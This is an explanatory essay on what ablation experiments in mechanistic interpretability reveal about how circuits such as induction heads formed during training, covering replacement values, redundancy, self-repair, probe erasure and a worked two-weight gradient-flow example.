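# What Ablation Experiments Can Show About How a Neural Network Circuit Formed During Training

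## What a circuit needs now and how it came to exist

An ablation experiment removes one part of a neural network and measures how the network's behaviour changes. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the study of which computations a trained network carries out, use these experiments to find the parts a behaviour depends on. If a behaviour collapses when a part is removed, that does not show that the part had to be in place before the behaviour could develop. The way a network's parts form helps explain why.

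### Training, attention heads and ablation

A neural network turns an input into an output through a long series of multiplications and additions. The numbers it multiplies by are called weights. In a language model, the input is text, cut into tokens (words or pieces of words), and the output is a probability for every token that might come next. The weights start at random values, and training adjusts them in a great many small steps. In each step, the model processes some text, and the loss measures how little probability it gave to the tokens that actually followed. An algorithm called gradient descent then works out whether slightly increasing or decreasing each weight would lower the loss, and shifts the weight a little in that direction. The network's internal parts form through these steps, without anyone designing them.

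Each training step overwrites the previous weights, but developers can save copies, called checkpoints, at chosen points. A circuit's actual history is the sequence of changes that formed it in one particular run, and checkpoints are samples from that history.

Most current language models are transformers, which are stacks of layers that each contain several attention heads. At each position in the text, a head scores that position and every earlier one, then copies information from the high-scoring positions into the current one. A head "attends" to a token when it gives that token's position a high score. Heads in later layers can use what earlier heads have copied. A component is any part of the network that an experimenter can intervene on, such as a head, a neuron, a whole layer, or a direction in the space of the network's activations (its intermediate values). A circuit is a subset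 of the network's components and connections that together carry out an identifiable computation.

To ablate a component, the experimenter replaces its output with an uninformative value, such as zero or the component's average output, and runs the model again. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, loosely compare this to a genetic knockout. *On the Mechanistic Interpretability of Neural Networks for Causality in Bio-statistics* (2025) gives the question that ablation is used to answer: "Is this component necessary for the observed behavior?" The experimenter does not train the model further after the ablation, so the ablated network does not reproduce any earlier stage of training.

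### The induction circuit and the moment it appears

One small circuit is the standard example in research on how circuits form. Take the sequence A B C A B, where each letter stands for a token, and suppose the tokens are random, so that nothing learned about ordinary text helps to continue it. The only clue is that B occurred once before and C followed it. A transformer can exploit that clue with two heads in different layers:

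- The previous-token head, in the earlier layer, copies into each position information about the token just before it. The position of C now carries a mark that amounts to "preceded by B".
- The induction head, in a later layer, operates at the final B. It gives a high score to earlier positions whose mark matches the current token, which here means the position of C, and raises the probability of the token at that position. The model predicts C.

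A single layer cannot do this. Olsson and colleagues explain that a head computes its score from the current token and the token it is scoring, but induction requires the token *before* the one being scored. A head in an earlier layer must first copy that information to the scored token's position. In a model with just one such pair of heads, zeroing either head ruins the prediction, because the induction head needs the mark left by the previous-token head and nothing else uses that mark.

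Olsson and colleagues at Anthropic followed 34 transformers through training to study in-context learning, which is the use of examples or patterns in the input without any change of weights. They measured it by how much lower the loss is at the 500th token of a text than at the 50th. This difference is below 0.15 nats (the unit of loss when using natural logarithms) early in training, rises to about 0.4 between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion training tokens, and then stays there. A difference of 0.4 nats means that the model gives the correct token about 1.5 times as much probability at the 500th token as at the 50th, taking the geometric average. In a series of small models with up to six layers, this rise happens at about 1 to 3 billion tokens, except in the one-layer models, which never show it.

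Induction heads appear in the same window. Olsson and colleagues identified them by their behaviour on repeated random sequences, where the head attends to the token that followed the current token's earlier occurrence and makes that token more likely. They call this episode, which also produces a visible bump in the loss curve, a phase change. The term also covers other cases in which the loss plateaus and then falls quickly.

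The paper openly discusses the limits of this coincidence as evidence. Induction heads and in-context learning might both follow from something else the model learns at that moment, such as how to pass information between layers at all. Time resolution is also limited. The larger models have only 14 or 15 checkpoints each, roughly one per doubling of the number of training steps, and the window from 2.5 to 5 billion tokens is itself one doubling. For those models, "abrupt" means little more than "between one checkpoint and the next". Most of the evidence that the change is abrupt therefore comes from the small models, which have 200 checkpoints each. Each model was also trained only once, and all models that shared a dataset saw the same examples in the same order.

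The token counts also vary with the training setup. Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025) report in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining* that a simple equation in batch size (how many texts go into one training step) and context size (how long each text is) predicts when induction heads form, regardless of model size.

### Four claims that are easy to confuse

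Suppose an experimenter zeroes the previous-token head in a finished model and finds that it no longer predicts C after A B C A B. Any of these statements might then come to mind:

- The prediction fails without the previous-token head in the model as it stands. This is present necessity, and it always refers to one checkpoint.
- Under the training conditions in question, the induction circuit would not have formed unless the previous-token head had formed. This is developmental necessity.
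- In this run, the previous-token head appeared before the induction head. This is a claim about order.
- The circuit grew gradually, or else it appeared abruptly. This is a claim about pace.

Of the claims on the list, the ablation tests only present necessity. It cannot test order or pace, because those concern change over time and the weights come from a single point in training. Developmental necessity is even harder to establish, because it depends on what would have happened in a training run where something kept the previous-token head from forming. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of mechanistic interpretability, makes the same distinction for this circuit. Ablating an induction head in the final model shows that the behaviour depends on that head at that checkpoint, but does not support the claim that the circuit's formation caused the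 ability to develop. For the stronger claim, the survey cites an experiment in which Olsson and colleagues changed the architecture so that the circuit could form more easily.

The historical claims do not imply one another either. The previous-token head might form first only because it is easier to learn, even if neither head depends on the other. A component might be necessary while a circuit forms but not afterwards. Whether the change looks gradual or sudden also depends on what one measures. Barez and colleagues cite controlled experiments in which individual heads gradually took on induction-like behaviour while the whole model's performance changed sharply.

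The data of Olsson and colleagues include a case where inferring how a circuit formed from what the model needs now gives the wrong answer. For each small model, they recorded the loss on 10,000 individual tokens before and after the phase change, and used the differences to describe what had changed. They then ablated heads one at a time and measured how far each ablation reversed those differences. In the six-layer model without MLPs (the blocks that process each position separately, between the attention layers), ablating one particular head has an effect similar to reversing the phase change. It would be wrong to infer from this that the head helped cause the phase change.

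The head cannot have caused the phase change, because it develops in the later half of a run of about 10 billion tokens, and in the small models the phase change is over by about 3 billion. It is also not an induction head. Olsson and colleagues list it among their unexplained curiosities and ask what it is. The ablation result correctly shows that the late model loses much of what the phase change brought when this head is removed. But it would be wrong to conclude from this that the head caused the phase change, and someone with only the final checkpoint could not have discovered the error.

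### Saphra's argument

In her 2023 article *Interpretability Creationism* in The Gradient, Naomi Saphra, who studies the training of language models, named the general mistake of examining only a model's final state and ignoring how it developed. She argues that a feature of a finished model can have several kinds of past. It may be vestigial, having lost a function it had early in training. It may depend on features that had to develop first, as a complex eye depends on light sensing. It may compete with another feature, so that the growth of one holds the other back. Or it may be a side effect of training that never did anything.

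Ablation is better at testing some of these possibilities than others. Removing a vestigial component or a side effect should leave behaviour mostly unchanged, so ablation can show that a component is idle now but not whether it was always idle. If a circuit once depended on a feature that has since disappeared, that feature can no longer be ablated. If two features competed, removing the one that won from the finished model does not show how the other would have developed without competition.

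Saphra also argues that interventions can be poor evidence even about how a network works now. An intervention puts the network into a state unlike those that occurred in training, and the resulting erratic behaviour may be mistaken for a finding. In a later interview, Quanta Magazine's *To Understand AI, Watch How It Evolves*, she gives the example of a neuron whose removal ruins a model's French. The neuron may simply interact strongly with the rest of the network, so removing it would do some kind of damage even if it had no special role in French.

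She also gives an example from her own work. Her coauthors had trained text classifiers repeatedly with different random seeds and found that the resulting models fell into clusters, which handled new inputs differently. They suspected that each run had got stuck in its own basin, a low region of the loss as a function of the weights. But the finished models were equally consistent with the possibility that one cluster held slower runs, which would have reached the better cluster with more training. When they looked at several checkpoints, they found that models near the centre of either cluster became more firmly attached to it as training went on. This supported the idea of basins, although some other models did cross over to the better cluster.

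*Features have life history. And we should care* (2026) offers some evidence on whether features depend on earlier ones. It tracks features across the training checkpoints of Pythia, a family of open language models, using sparse autoencoders (tools that break a network's activations down into many features, few of them active at once). Some features keep a stable firing pattern from the opening phase of training. By the end, 64% of the active features in the model with 160 million parameters belong to a hierarchy organised around these early features, as do 53% in the model with 410 million. This can't be seen from the trained model alone. The hierarchy, in which broad early features contain the firing patterns of narrower later ones, is evidence of the order in which features formed, but it doesn't show whether the later features would have failed to form without the early ones.

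Saphra would probably not object, because her essay concedes the point. Causal claims need interventions, she writes, and even claims that rest on observations of training may need experimental confirmation. She also grants that some claims require no training history: a finished model suffices to establish that a neuron activates in the presence of some property, or that some type of information remains accessible inside the network. (Her parallel is that even ancient people could see the purpose of many organs: eyes see, hearts pump blood, "and brains are refrigerators". The joke takes back a little of the concession.)

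She makes the modest proposal that anyone who analyses a finished model should repeat the analysis on several earlier checkpoints. By her own standard, this can establish the order and pace of changes during training but cannot by itself establish developmental necessity. She says it takes very little effort, which is true for model families with public checkpoints, such as Pythia. It is often impossible for proprietary models, as she acknowledges in Quanta Magazine, because companies rarely release intermediate checkpoints, and access to more than one training run of a large model is even rarer.

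### The position paper of 2026 and its opponents

In *Position*, a paper for the International Conference on Machine Learning, Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026) make the same case on a larger scale. Saphra is a co-author and also contributed to the survey by Barez and colleagues, so the three texts are not independent. The paper describes models as "snapshots of time-evolving processes". Its authors accept that asking why a model produced a given output on a given input is useful, for instance in product quality assurance, but they consider it more scientific to ask why the model developed the behaviour. They complain that most circuit analysis studies a single model, often at a single checkpoint, so when someone finds a circuit in GPT-2 Small, an early OpenAI language model, nobody typically knows whether it also exists in the next larger model, under another random seed or midway through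 training.

Their example of success is induction heads, since researchers have examined the link with in-context learning throughout training and in different settings. Their cautionary example is a kind of neuron in image classifiers that seemed important but turned out to be a remnant of early training. They would measure progress by whether researchers can predict a property of a model before its training ends, redirect a run that is going wrong, and eventually design training that reliably produces the desired properties.

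Biderman and colleagues reply to four opposing views. The first is that large-scale experiments, benchmarks and repairs after training are enough as long as systems keep improving. They acknowledge the success of this approach, but answer that nobody can anticipate failures without predictive theories and that success at one scale offers limited guidance at the next. Sceptics also argue that networks are too complex for such theories, or that training is too random. Biderman and colleagues respond that partial theories already work, such as scaling laws, which forecast a model's loss from its size and computing budget, and that genetics and thermodynamics deal well with random processes. The last view is that research should be automated, even if no human can interpret the results. They argue that this gives faster iteration on systems whose failures remain poorly understood.

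The remaining view, from safety work, is that developers will deploy models before understanding them, so they should reduce harm now with fixes applied after training. The authors call this concern legitimate and want to supplement such fixes, not replace them.

These opponents can all accept that a component's present necessity is different from its history. They dispute whether the history is worth the effort of studying, and for someone who only wants to know which heads a deployed model relies on today, Saphra's concession suggests that it may not be. In answer to the safety pragmatists, the paper goes further and attributes many recurring failures, such as jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's safeguards), directly to the habit of fixing models after training. This is also a claim about origins, and it needs the same kind of support as a claim about how a circuit formed. Here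 that would be a comparison with models whose developers dealt with the problem during training.

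## Ablating the finished model

The simplest ablation experiment needs only the final weights. The experimenter runs the model twice on the same inputs, once intact and once with a component ablated. The ablation effect is the difference in loss between the two runs, or the drop in accuracy for tasks with right answers. Researchers usually take a large effect as proof that the behaviour depends on the component, and an effect near zero as proof that it does not. Both conclusions can be wrong even about the finished model, regardless of how it was trained.

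### What replaces the component

Later layers still read from where the ablated component wrote its output, so the experimenter has to put something there. Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, distinguish two ways the replacement does damage. In deletion, the model loses what the component had computed about this particular input. In what they call spoofing, the replacement gives later layers false information about the input. That information may fit some other input, or it may contradict what the remaining components have computed. If it contradicts them, later layers receive a combination of values that never occurred in training, and because training never corrected their response to it, the output can be erratic. Only the damage from deletion bears on whether the model needs the component.

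Their remedy, optimal ablation, replaces the component's output with the constant that minimizes the ablated model's loss. Any replacement that does not depend on the input removes all the information the component provided about that input, so if two such values do different amounts of damage, the extra damage cannot come from deletion. The least harmful constant therefore gives the closest estimate of the damage from deletion, and any further damage from another value is spoofing. Choosing the value at random cannot give a lower expected loss, because the expected loss is an average over constants and cannot be lower than the loss from the best one.

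Li and Janson compared the methods on GPT-2 small using indirect object identification, a task in which the model has to continue a sentence like "When Anna and Tom met, Tom handed a letter to" with "Anna". The last column of the table gives the effect of the optimal constant as a share of each method's effect, for the median attention head or MLP block.

| Method | What goes in the component's place | Optimal effect as a share of this effect |
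|---|---|---|
| Zero | Zeros | 11.1% |
| Resample | The component's output on another, randomly chosen input | 17.7% |
| Mean | The component's average output | 33.0% |
| Counterfactual | Its output on a matched input, here the same sentence with other names | 88.9% |
| Optimal | The constant that does least damage | 100% |

For a typical component, almost nine tenths of the damage from zeroing came from the zeros disrupting later layers. Counterfactual ablation comes much closer to the optimal value, but it requires a suitable matched input for every sentence, and for many behaviours there is no obvious way to construct one.

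The replacement also affects what counts as part of the behaviour. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, show this with a tiny transformer built by a compiler rather than trained, so they know exactly how it works. At each position, it outputs the proportion of characters so far that are an "x". One attention head uses a particular connection only to get the positions of the tokens. Positions are the same for every input, so resampling this connection changes nothing, but zeroing it removes the positions, which makes the connection necessary only under zeroing. Both results are valid, and which one applies depends on whether working out the positions is part of the task.

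Trained models show the same sensitivity. "Interpretability in the Wild" identified GPT-2 small's circuit for indirect object identification. With everything outside it ablated, the circuit recovered 87% of the full model's preference for the right name. When Miller and colleagues instead ablated individual connections, at the token positions the circuit specifies, the median score was well above 100%. They also compared the procedures of seven published studies and found that no two were the same. A claim that a model now needs a component is therefore incomplete unless it specifies the checkpoint, the replacement value and the measure.

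### Removing one head and keeping only one

Redundancy causes a different problem, because a careful ablation can give a correct number and still leave a false impression. Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024) give the clearest example in *What needs to go right for an induction head?*. They trained a two-layer transformer without MLPs on short sequences containing two images of handwritten characters, each followed by its label, and then a query character of the same class as one of the first two. The labels change at random between sequences, so memorising them doesn't help. The model has to find the matching character in the context and copy the label that followed it, which is what an induction circuit does. Guessing between the two labels would give 50% accuracy, and the trained network reaches 99.99%.

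Its second layer has eight heads. Removing Head 3 lowers accuracy by about one percentage point, and removing any other single head has almost no visible effect. Yet the correct answers must come through the second layer, because accuracy fell only to 99.98% when Singh and colleagues cut the direct route from the first-layer heads to the output and left the second layer's attention and inputs as they were. Someone with only the eight single-head results might wrongly conclude that seven of the heads do nothing and Head 3 does very little.

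They then turned the experiment round. In a keep-only ablation, the experimenter silences every head in the layer except one and measures what that head can do alone. Head 3 alone reaches about 98%. Several others also do well alone, and how well they do tracks how much more attention they pay to the correct label than to the wrong one. The seven other heads together, without Head 3, also reach about 98%. (The paper is slightly inconsistent here: a loss of one point would leave nearly 99%.)

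Singh and colleagues describe the heads as additive, meaning that each adds some weight to the correct label. This is hard to see from accuracy, because once the correct label is ahead, further support does not change the answer. The effect of removing Head 3 looks larger in the error rate, which rises at least a hundredfold, from about one in 10,000 sequences to one or two in 100.

The first layer is also redundant. Any one of its three previous-token heads is enough to bring at least one of the strongest induction heads above chance. By contrast, in the minimal circuit, which has one head of each kind, zeroing either head ruins the prediction. Singh and colleagues warn that experiments that only remove parts may lead researchers to conclude wrongly that some parts have no role in a function. Keep-only ablation can instead overstate a head's role. It shows what the head can do when the rest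 of its layer is silent, which never happened in training, and the head may contribute less than that in the intact network.

Language models show redundancy on a larger scale. Wang (2026), in *The Communication Map of a Transformer*, used only the weights of GPT-2 small to estimate which of its 144 heads can pass information to which others, and grouped the heads accordingly. One group of thirty contains all five heads that behave as induction heads in the standard tests. To measure copying, Wang gave the model 128 random tokens followed by an exact repeat, and calculated the induction gain, which is the average loss on the first block minus the average loss on the second. Only copying can produce this gain, since random tokens are otherwise unpredictable.

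Fixing the outputs of the five induction heads at their averages removes 60.8% of the gain, so about two fifths of the copying still happens by some other route when they are fixed. Fixing all thirty heads removes 94.7%, whereas fixing random sets of thirty, spread over the layers in the same way, removes a median of 1.9%. The heads outside the five have almost no effect when fixed one at a time, and Wang concludes that they perform induction redundantly. Some of the thirty may only supply the others with information, so the result does not show that the model has thirty induction heads.

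### Self-repair

The heads on that other route may have been contributing all along, or they may have changed their output because the five induction heads were ablated. The second possibility is self-repair, in which other components offset the effect of an ablation within the same forward pass (a single run from input to output). The weights stay fixed, so self-repair involves no relearning.

*Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) traces the discovery that networks compensate for ablation to work on the circuit for indirect object identification. The name mover heads in GPT-2 small copy the correct name into the output. When researchers ablated them, other heads began to promote that name, and heads that normally suppress it did so less. Later work found similar compensation between whole layers of Chinchilla 7B, a DeepMind language model, and named it the Hydra effect.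 Rushing and Nanda then traced part of the effect to normalisation, a step that rescales activations, and part to a few late neurons that normally counteract an earlier head but do so less when it is ablated. They thought the process was noisy and unlikely to have a single mechanism.

Ahmad and colleagues argue that there is a single mechanism, in which some components constantly oppose a signal in proportion to its strength. In their view, removing the signal also removes the opposition, which only looks like repair.

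To test this, they had to vary the signal gradually instead of deleting it. They asked four open models, with 7 to 9 billion parameters each, to judge statements true or false, and paired each true statement with a false one that differed only in the fact asserted. In each model, one or two neurons carry slightly more than half of the total effect on the verdict. Ahmad and colleagues set these core neurons to a series of doses, written λ. At λ = 1 a neuron has its normal value, at λ = −1 it has the value that it takes on the opposite statement, and at λ = 0 it is halfway between them and favours neither answer. They then measured how much each later component contributed to the correct verdict at each dose, and fitted a straight line:

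E(λ) = own + γλ

Here "own" is what the component contributes when the core neurons are neutral, and γ is how strongly it responds to them. A component with negative γ is a counterweight. Suppose own is 1 and γ is −3. In the intact model the component contributes 1 − 3 = −2, which works against the correct verdict. With the signal removed it contributes +1. An experimenter who sees only these two values will think the component has changed its role and now supports the correct verdict, as a backup would. Testing intermediate doses can distinguish a counterweight from a true backup, because a backup would stay at its resting level until the signal had dropped far enough and only then rise.

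The lines fit fairly well. Of 81 later components, 68 have a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of these are counterweights. Lines fitted to three doses also predict the doses in between, with an R² (the share of variation the line explains) of 0.65 to 0.91 depending on the model. In GPT-2 small, seven of the ten heads the method can reach follow such a line, all of them counterweights.

The evidence has limits, some of which Ahmad and colleagues point out. They studied mainly one task, at one position in the text, and they chose the components for their links to words about truth and falsehood. Thirteen components and three heads also do not clearly follow the rule, so some true backups may exist.

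Their scale can also measure how far an ordinary ablation overshoots. Suppose that a core neuron has the value 6 on a true statement and 4 on its false partner. Setting it to 5 removes the difference. Setting it to 0 corresponds to λ = −5 on the true statement, because 0 is five times as far below the midpoint as the false statement's value is. Zeroing this neuron would therefore send a signal for "false" at five times the usual strength instead of silencing the neuron, which is spoofing in Li and Janson's sense.

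### Causes that an ablation misses

Philosophers have long known a version of this problem. On a counterfactual theory of causation, one event causes another if the second would not have happened without the first. Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, applies a standard counterexample to this theory in the context of interpretability. In overdetermination, Suzy and Billy throw rocks that hit a bottle at the same moment. Either rock alone would have broken it, so by this test neither rock caused it to break. In pre-emption, Suzy's rock arrives first and breaks the bottle, but Billy's would have broken it if hers had been stopped.

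Two neurons might each be enough to push a third close to its maximum. Removing either leaves the third almost unchanged, so a search that removes one component at a time scores both near zero. Mueller counts backup heads and the Hydra effect as pre-emption, in which the first component, while active, cancels the influence of the second. If the backup is perfect, removing the first component doesn't change the output. If it is imperfect, the search finds the first component but still misses the backup, which has an effect only once the first is gone. Ahmad and colleagues' findings don't fit this account neatly, because a counterweight already acts against the first component in the intact model.

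Mueller wrote in 2024 that nobody had yet shown true overdetermination in a large language model, and he thought the effects of parallel components would more often add up, with each making a measurable difference. The effects of the heads that Singh and colleagues studied do add up, but the heads look overdetermined mainly because accuracy has a ceiling. A finer measure such as the loss can therefore reveal some causes that accuracy misses.

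For the rest, Mueller recommends ablating sets of components, and activating a component where it is normally inactive to see whether that produces the behaviour. Testing sets takes the most compute because there are so many of them. GPT-2 small has 10,296 pairs of heads, and every additional head in a model doubles the number of possible sets. Wang's map narrows the search by using the weights to find heads that may belong together.

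A component can also matter to an intermediate step but not to the output. Mueller borrows another example from philosophy, in which a hiker ducks because a boulder is rolling towards her and survives because she ducked. Each step depends on the one before, but her survival does not depend on the boulder. An earlier study of Pythia 70M, which kept only parts with an effect on the output, had found a feature that continues numbered lists, apparently with nothing feeding into it. When Mueller measured effects on the feature itself, he found earlier features that detect particular numbers, lists of numbers and rising sequences, all of which are relevant to how the circuit is put together.

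### Effects that are too broad and removals that fail

A large effect can mislead too. Removing the neuron ruins a model's French, but Saphra worried that it might damage almost anything else as well. Li and Subramani (2026) tested whole circuits for this problem in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* In five models, they used two automatic methods to find circuits for six tasks, including addition, indirect object identification and school science questions. For each task, they compared the damage from ablating its own circuit with the damage from ablating the other tasks' circuits.

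For circuits made of attention heads and MLP blocks, the choice of which circuit to remove made little difference to a task's accuracy. Removing the task's own circuit lowered accuracy by an average of only 0.7 or 5.4 percentage points more than removing another circuit, depending on the method used to find the circuits. Yet most of these circuits pass the usual test of necessity, because removing them does more harm than removing random components of the same number and type. The circuits largely share the same MLP blocks. In the 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 model, the six circuits found by one method had 17 components in common, 14 of which were MLP blocks. The model may need these blocks for nearly everything it does.

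Circuits made of individual neurons were much more specific, with gaps of 29.4 and 26.8 points, but they varied more between examples. The neurons that appeared in at least half of a task's examples made up about 4% of the circuit for a typical example, compared with roughly 80 to 90% for the larger components. Li and Subramani conclude that neither level of detail gives circuits that are both stable within a task and specific to it.

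The other test concerns ablations of a single direction. Researchers often train a probe, a simple classifier that predicts some quantity from a layer's activations, and then remove the direction defined by the probe's weights to see whether the model uses that quantity. In *Refit the Probe*, Jiang (2026) also trained a new probe after the removal. The new probe should fail if the information is gone, but in nearly every case it did as well as the old one. In one small model that tracks whether a string contains an odd number of ones, probe accuracy was 0.987 before the removal and 0.988 after.

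For example, suppose a layer stores the same value y twice, as (y, y), and the probe reads the first copy. Deleting that copy leaves (0, y), from which a new probe can read y just as well. If the rest of the model uses the first copy, performance collapses even though y is still there. If it uses the second, performance doesn't change even though the model needs y. The experimenter can't tell from either outcome whether the model needs y.

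Jiang therefore removed directions one after another, training a new probe each time, until no linear probe could beat chance or 100 directions had been removed. This eliminated between 78% and 98% of the models' accuracy above chance in nine of ten combinations of task and architecture, while removing the same number of random directions eliminated at most 3.9%. Two of the tasks, the odd-or-even task and one on combining permutations, had looked insensitive to ablation because removing a single direction, which lowered accuracy by at most 4.9%, was too little.

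This stronger test also has gaps. In 12 of 15 combinations across the study's three tasks, some or all runs hit the limit before a probe's accuracy had fallen to chance. In larger pretrained models, the erasure was complete in only 4 of 16 cases. In one run, the erasure succeeded and the model still solved the task. Jiang adds that a quantity may survive in a form that no linear probe can read.

### From present effect to past role

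Even a sound ablation result on the finished model does not show whether the most important part formed first. In the network of Singh and colleagues, a record of the heads' attention during training shows that Head 3, the one whose removal hurts performance, was also the first to become an induction head. But in the six-layer model of Olsson and colleagues, the head whose removal resembles undoing the phase change formed after the phase change was over.

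Head 3 may not have been necessary for the circuit to form, either. The other seven heads still reach about 98% without it in the finished network, but they learned alongside it, and the final weights don't show how they would have developed without it. Singh and colleagues had to train new networks, with the rest of the second layer switched off throughout, to find out what a single head could learn without the others.

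When self-repair preserves a behaviour after a component is ablated, this does not show that the model could have developed the behaviour without that component. The backup may have formed only because the component was there. Conversely, training might make up for a loss that the finished model cannot offset. Self-repair happens in one forward pass with fixed weights, whereas a model that lacked the component during training would have had thousands of updates in which to find another solution.

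The broader results also leave the training history open. The MLP blocks that all six of Li and Subramani's tasks rely on could have been general-purpose from early in training, or they could have acquired their many uses late. A direction that Jiang can delete without harm might have been where the model first stored a quantity, with the other copies added later.

When Singh and colleagues cut the direct route from the first-layer heads to the output in the finished network, accuracy fell by only a hundredth of a percentage point. The same cut at earlier checkpoints raised the loss noticeably, so those heads had once helped to produce the answer directly.

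## Why a circuit with only indispensable parts can grow gradually

The minimal induction circuit can form gradually, even though zeroing either of its heads ruins the prediction. Someone might argue from that result that the circuit must have appeared all at once. According to this argument, a network with only one of the heads predicts no better than a network with neither, so gradient descent, which follows reductions in the loss, could not have built the circuit step by step. Opponents of evolutionary theory make the same argument about organs they call irreducibly complex.

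This argument's assumptions about the finished circuit may all be true. Its error is treating an unfinished circuit as a finished one with a part missing. A network with two weights is enough to show the difference.

### A network with two weights

Suppose a network has two weights, a and b, and its output is their product, ab. The correct output is 1, and the loss is (1 − ab)²/2, which is zero when ab = 1. Setting either weight to zero makes the output zero and raises the loss to 1/2, which is also the loss when both weights are zero. Each weight is therefore indispensable, and neither lowers the loss when the other is zero.

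Gradient descent moves a weight further where the slope of the loss is steeper. As the steps get smaller and smaller, the path of the weights approaches a smooth curve called the gradient flow. For this network the rates of change over training time t are:

a′ = b(1 − ab)

b′ = a(1 − ab)

The term 1 − ab is the remaining error. The rate for a also contains b, and the rate for b contains a. While the output is too low, a grows whenever b is above zero. A tiny b makes a grow slightly, and the larger a then makes b grow a little faster.

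If both weights start at 0.01, they stay equal, because they follow the same rule. Their product p = ab changes at the rate a′b + ab′ = (a² + b²)(1 − p). Since a and b are equal, a² + b² is 2p, so

p′ = 2p(1 − p)

This equation describes an S-shaped curve. While p is small, it doubles about every 0.35 units of time, and it levels off as it approaches 1.

| Time t | Each weight | Output p | Loss | Extra loss if either weight is zeroed |
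|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01 | 0.0001 | 0.4999 | 0.0001 |
| 2.3 | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.490 | 0.010 |
| 4.6 | 0.71 | 0.50 | 0.125 | 0.375 |
| 6.9 | 0.995 | 0.99 | 0.00005 | 0.49995 |

By t = 2.3 both weights have grown tenfold, but the loss has fallen by only about 2%, so a plot of the loss looks flat over this stretch. Then, between t = 3.5 and t = 5.7, the loss drops from 81% of its starting value to 1%. The weights never jump, and neither is ever present without the other.

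This run passes through weak versions of the whole circuit, never through a state with one strong weight and one absent weight. The argument against gradual growth relies on that state, which would indeed be useless. With both weights at 0.1, the network produces 1% of the correct output, which is enough to lower the loss, and gradient descent can follow even a slight slope. The last column shows that each weight also became necessary gradually. Zeroing a weight barely reduces performance at first but removes almost all of it by the end.

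### Different histories behind one ablation result

If the same network starts from a = 1 and b = 0, b grows at once because a is large. At first a does not move because b is zero, but it rises as b grows, and the flow ends near a = 1.27 and b = 0.79, whose product is 1. The output reaches 0.5 at t = 0.6 and 0.99 at t = 2.6, with no plateau this time.

In this run, one part was in place before the other, although it had no effect on the output by itself. Starting from a = 0 and b = 1 reverses the order. In a larger network, the earlier part might have been there because of the random starting weights or because it served another purpose.

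Ablation cannot distinguish these histories. In every case the finished network has zero loss, and zeroing either weight raises the loss to 1/2. Reducing a weight without zeroing it doesn't help, since halving either weight halves the output whether the weights are 1 and 1 or 1.27 and 0.79.

However, someone who has the final weights and knows that training followed the gradient flow can tell which of the two runs produced them. Under this flow, a² and b² both change at the rate 2ab(1 − ab), so their difference a² − b² stays constant. It is 0 in the run that starts with equal weights and 1 in the run that starts from a = 1 and b = 0, where a² ends at about 1.62 and b² at about 0.62.

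The clue is still limited, because the conserved quantity identifies the curve along which the weights moved but not where on the curve they began. For example, a run that starts from a = 2 and b = 1.73 also has a² − b² = 1, and it ends at the same weights, 1.27 and 0.79. In that run, however, the output falls from about 3.5 to 1, so the circuit formed by shrinking instead of growing.

*Algorithmic Regularization in Learning Deep Homogeneous Models* (2018) proves that gradient flow also preserves a similar difference at every neuron of a fully connected network, namely the sum of the squared incoming weights minus the sum of the squared outgoing weights. This follows from a symmetry. In the two-weight network, the loss depends only on ab, so doubling a and halving b doesn't change it. In physics, Noether's theorem links symmetries to conserved quantities in this way, and *Benign Loss Landscapes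 Can Coexist with Worst-Case Hardness* (2026) derives a similar conservation law for a wider class of models built by multiplying arrays of weights together.

Real training differs from gradient flow in three ways that matter here. First, it takes steps of finite size. In the two-weight network, one step with learning rate η (the step size) multiplies a² − b² by 1 − η²(1 − ab)². With η = 0.1 and an output between 0 and 1, a² − b² shrinks by at most 1% per step, and it stops shrinking once the error is gone. *Symmetries, flat minima, and the conserved quantities of gradient flow* (2022) reports similar results for larger, two-layer networks trained with learning rates of 0.1, 0.01 and 0.001. The conserved quantity changed little relative to the size of its terms, and stayed constant after the loss had converged.

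The conserved quantity also depends on the optimizer. *Noether* (2021) gives one quantity for plain gradient flow and a different one for Nesterov's method, which carries part of each update over into the next. Inferring anything about a network's past from such a quantity therefore requires knowing which algorithm trained the network.

Weight decay does more damage. It pulls every weight towards zero in proportion to its size, which adds −λa to the rate for a and −λb to the rate for b. Working out the rate of change again gives

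(a² − b²)′ = −2λ(a² − b²)

so the difference decays exponentially. With λ = 0.01 it halves about every 35 units of time, and after 350 units less than a thousandth is left. Both runs then end with a and b close to 0.995. Once this has happened, no analysis of the final weights, by ablation or otherwise, can recover which weight came first.

### Where the argument is right

At a = b = 0, both rates are zero, so neither weight grows. Any pair of positive starting weights eventually grows, but the closer they start to zero, the longer this takes. If both start equal, every tenfold reduction in their size lengthens the plateau by 2.3 units of time. If the weights start at 0.01 and −0.01, their opposite signs make each push the other towards zero, and the circuit never forms.

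So the argument holds for parts that are completely absent. It also has force in some tasks where parts are present but partial knowledge doesn't help. The standard example is subset parity. The input is a string of n random bits, each written as +1 or −1, and the correct answer is the product of the bits at k fixed positions. The learner isn't told the positions and has to find them from many inputs with their answers.

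Suppose the first three bits are the secret ones. Knowing only the first two doesn't help, because the third is equally likely to keep or reverse the sign of their product. The product of any wrong set of bits matches the answer exactly half the time, so a learner that has found two of the three bits and tests their product scores the same as one that has found none.

A post on the forum LessWrong, *the subset parity learning problem much more than you wanted*, describes this as a lack of incremental pathways: no sequence of simpler algorithms leads to the answer with each one improving accuracy. The post considers the general version of the task, where any of the 2ⁿ subsets may be the secret one. It argues that no network of practical size, trained by gradient descent on such examples for a practical time, will reach even 51% accuracy, except with a probability that shrinks exponentially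 as n grows. (Here "practical" means growing no faster than some power of n.)

Yet a network of modest size can compute the answer, and solving a system of linear equations recovers the secret bits from about 2n examples. Gradient descent fails because it uses only averages over examples, and the part of the average that depends on the secret subset is far smaller than the noise. The post gives an intuition for this rather than a full proof, but Abbe and Sandon (2018), in *Provable limitations of deep learning*, prove failures of this kind for certain deep learning algorithms and treat parity as the extreme case.

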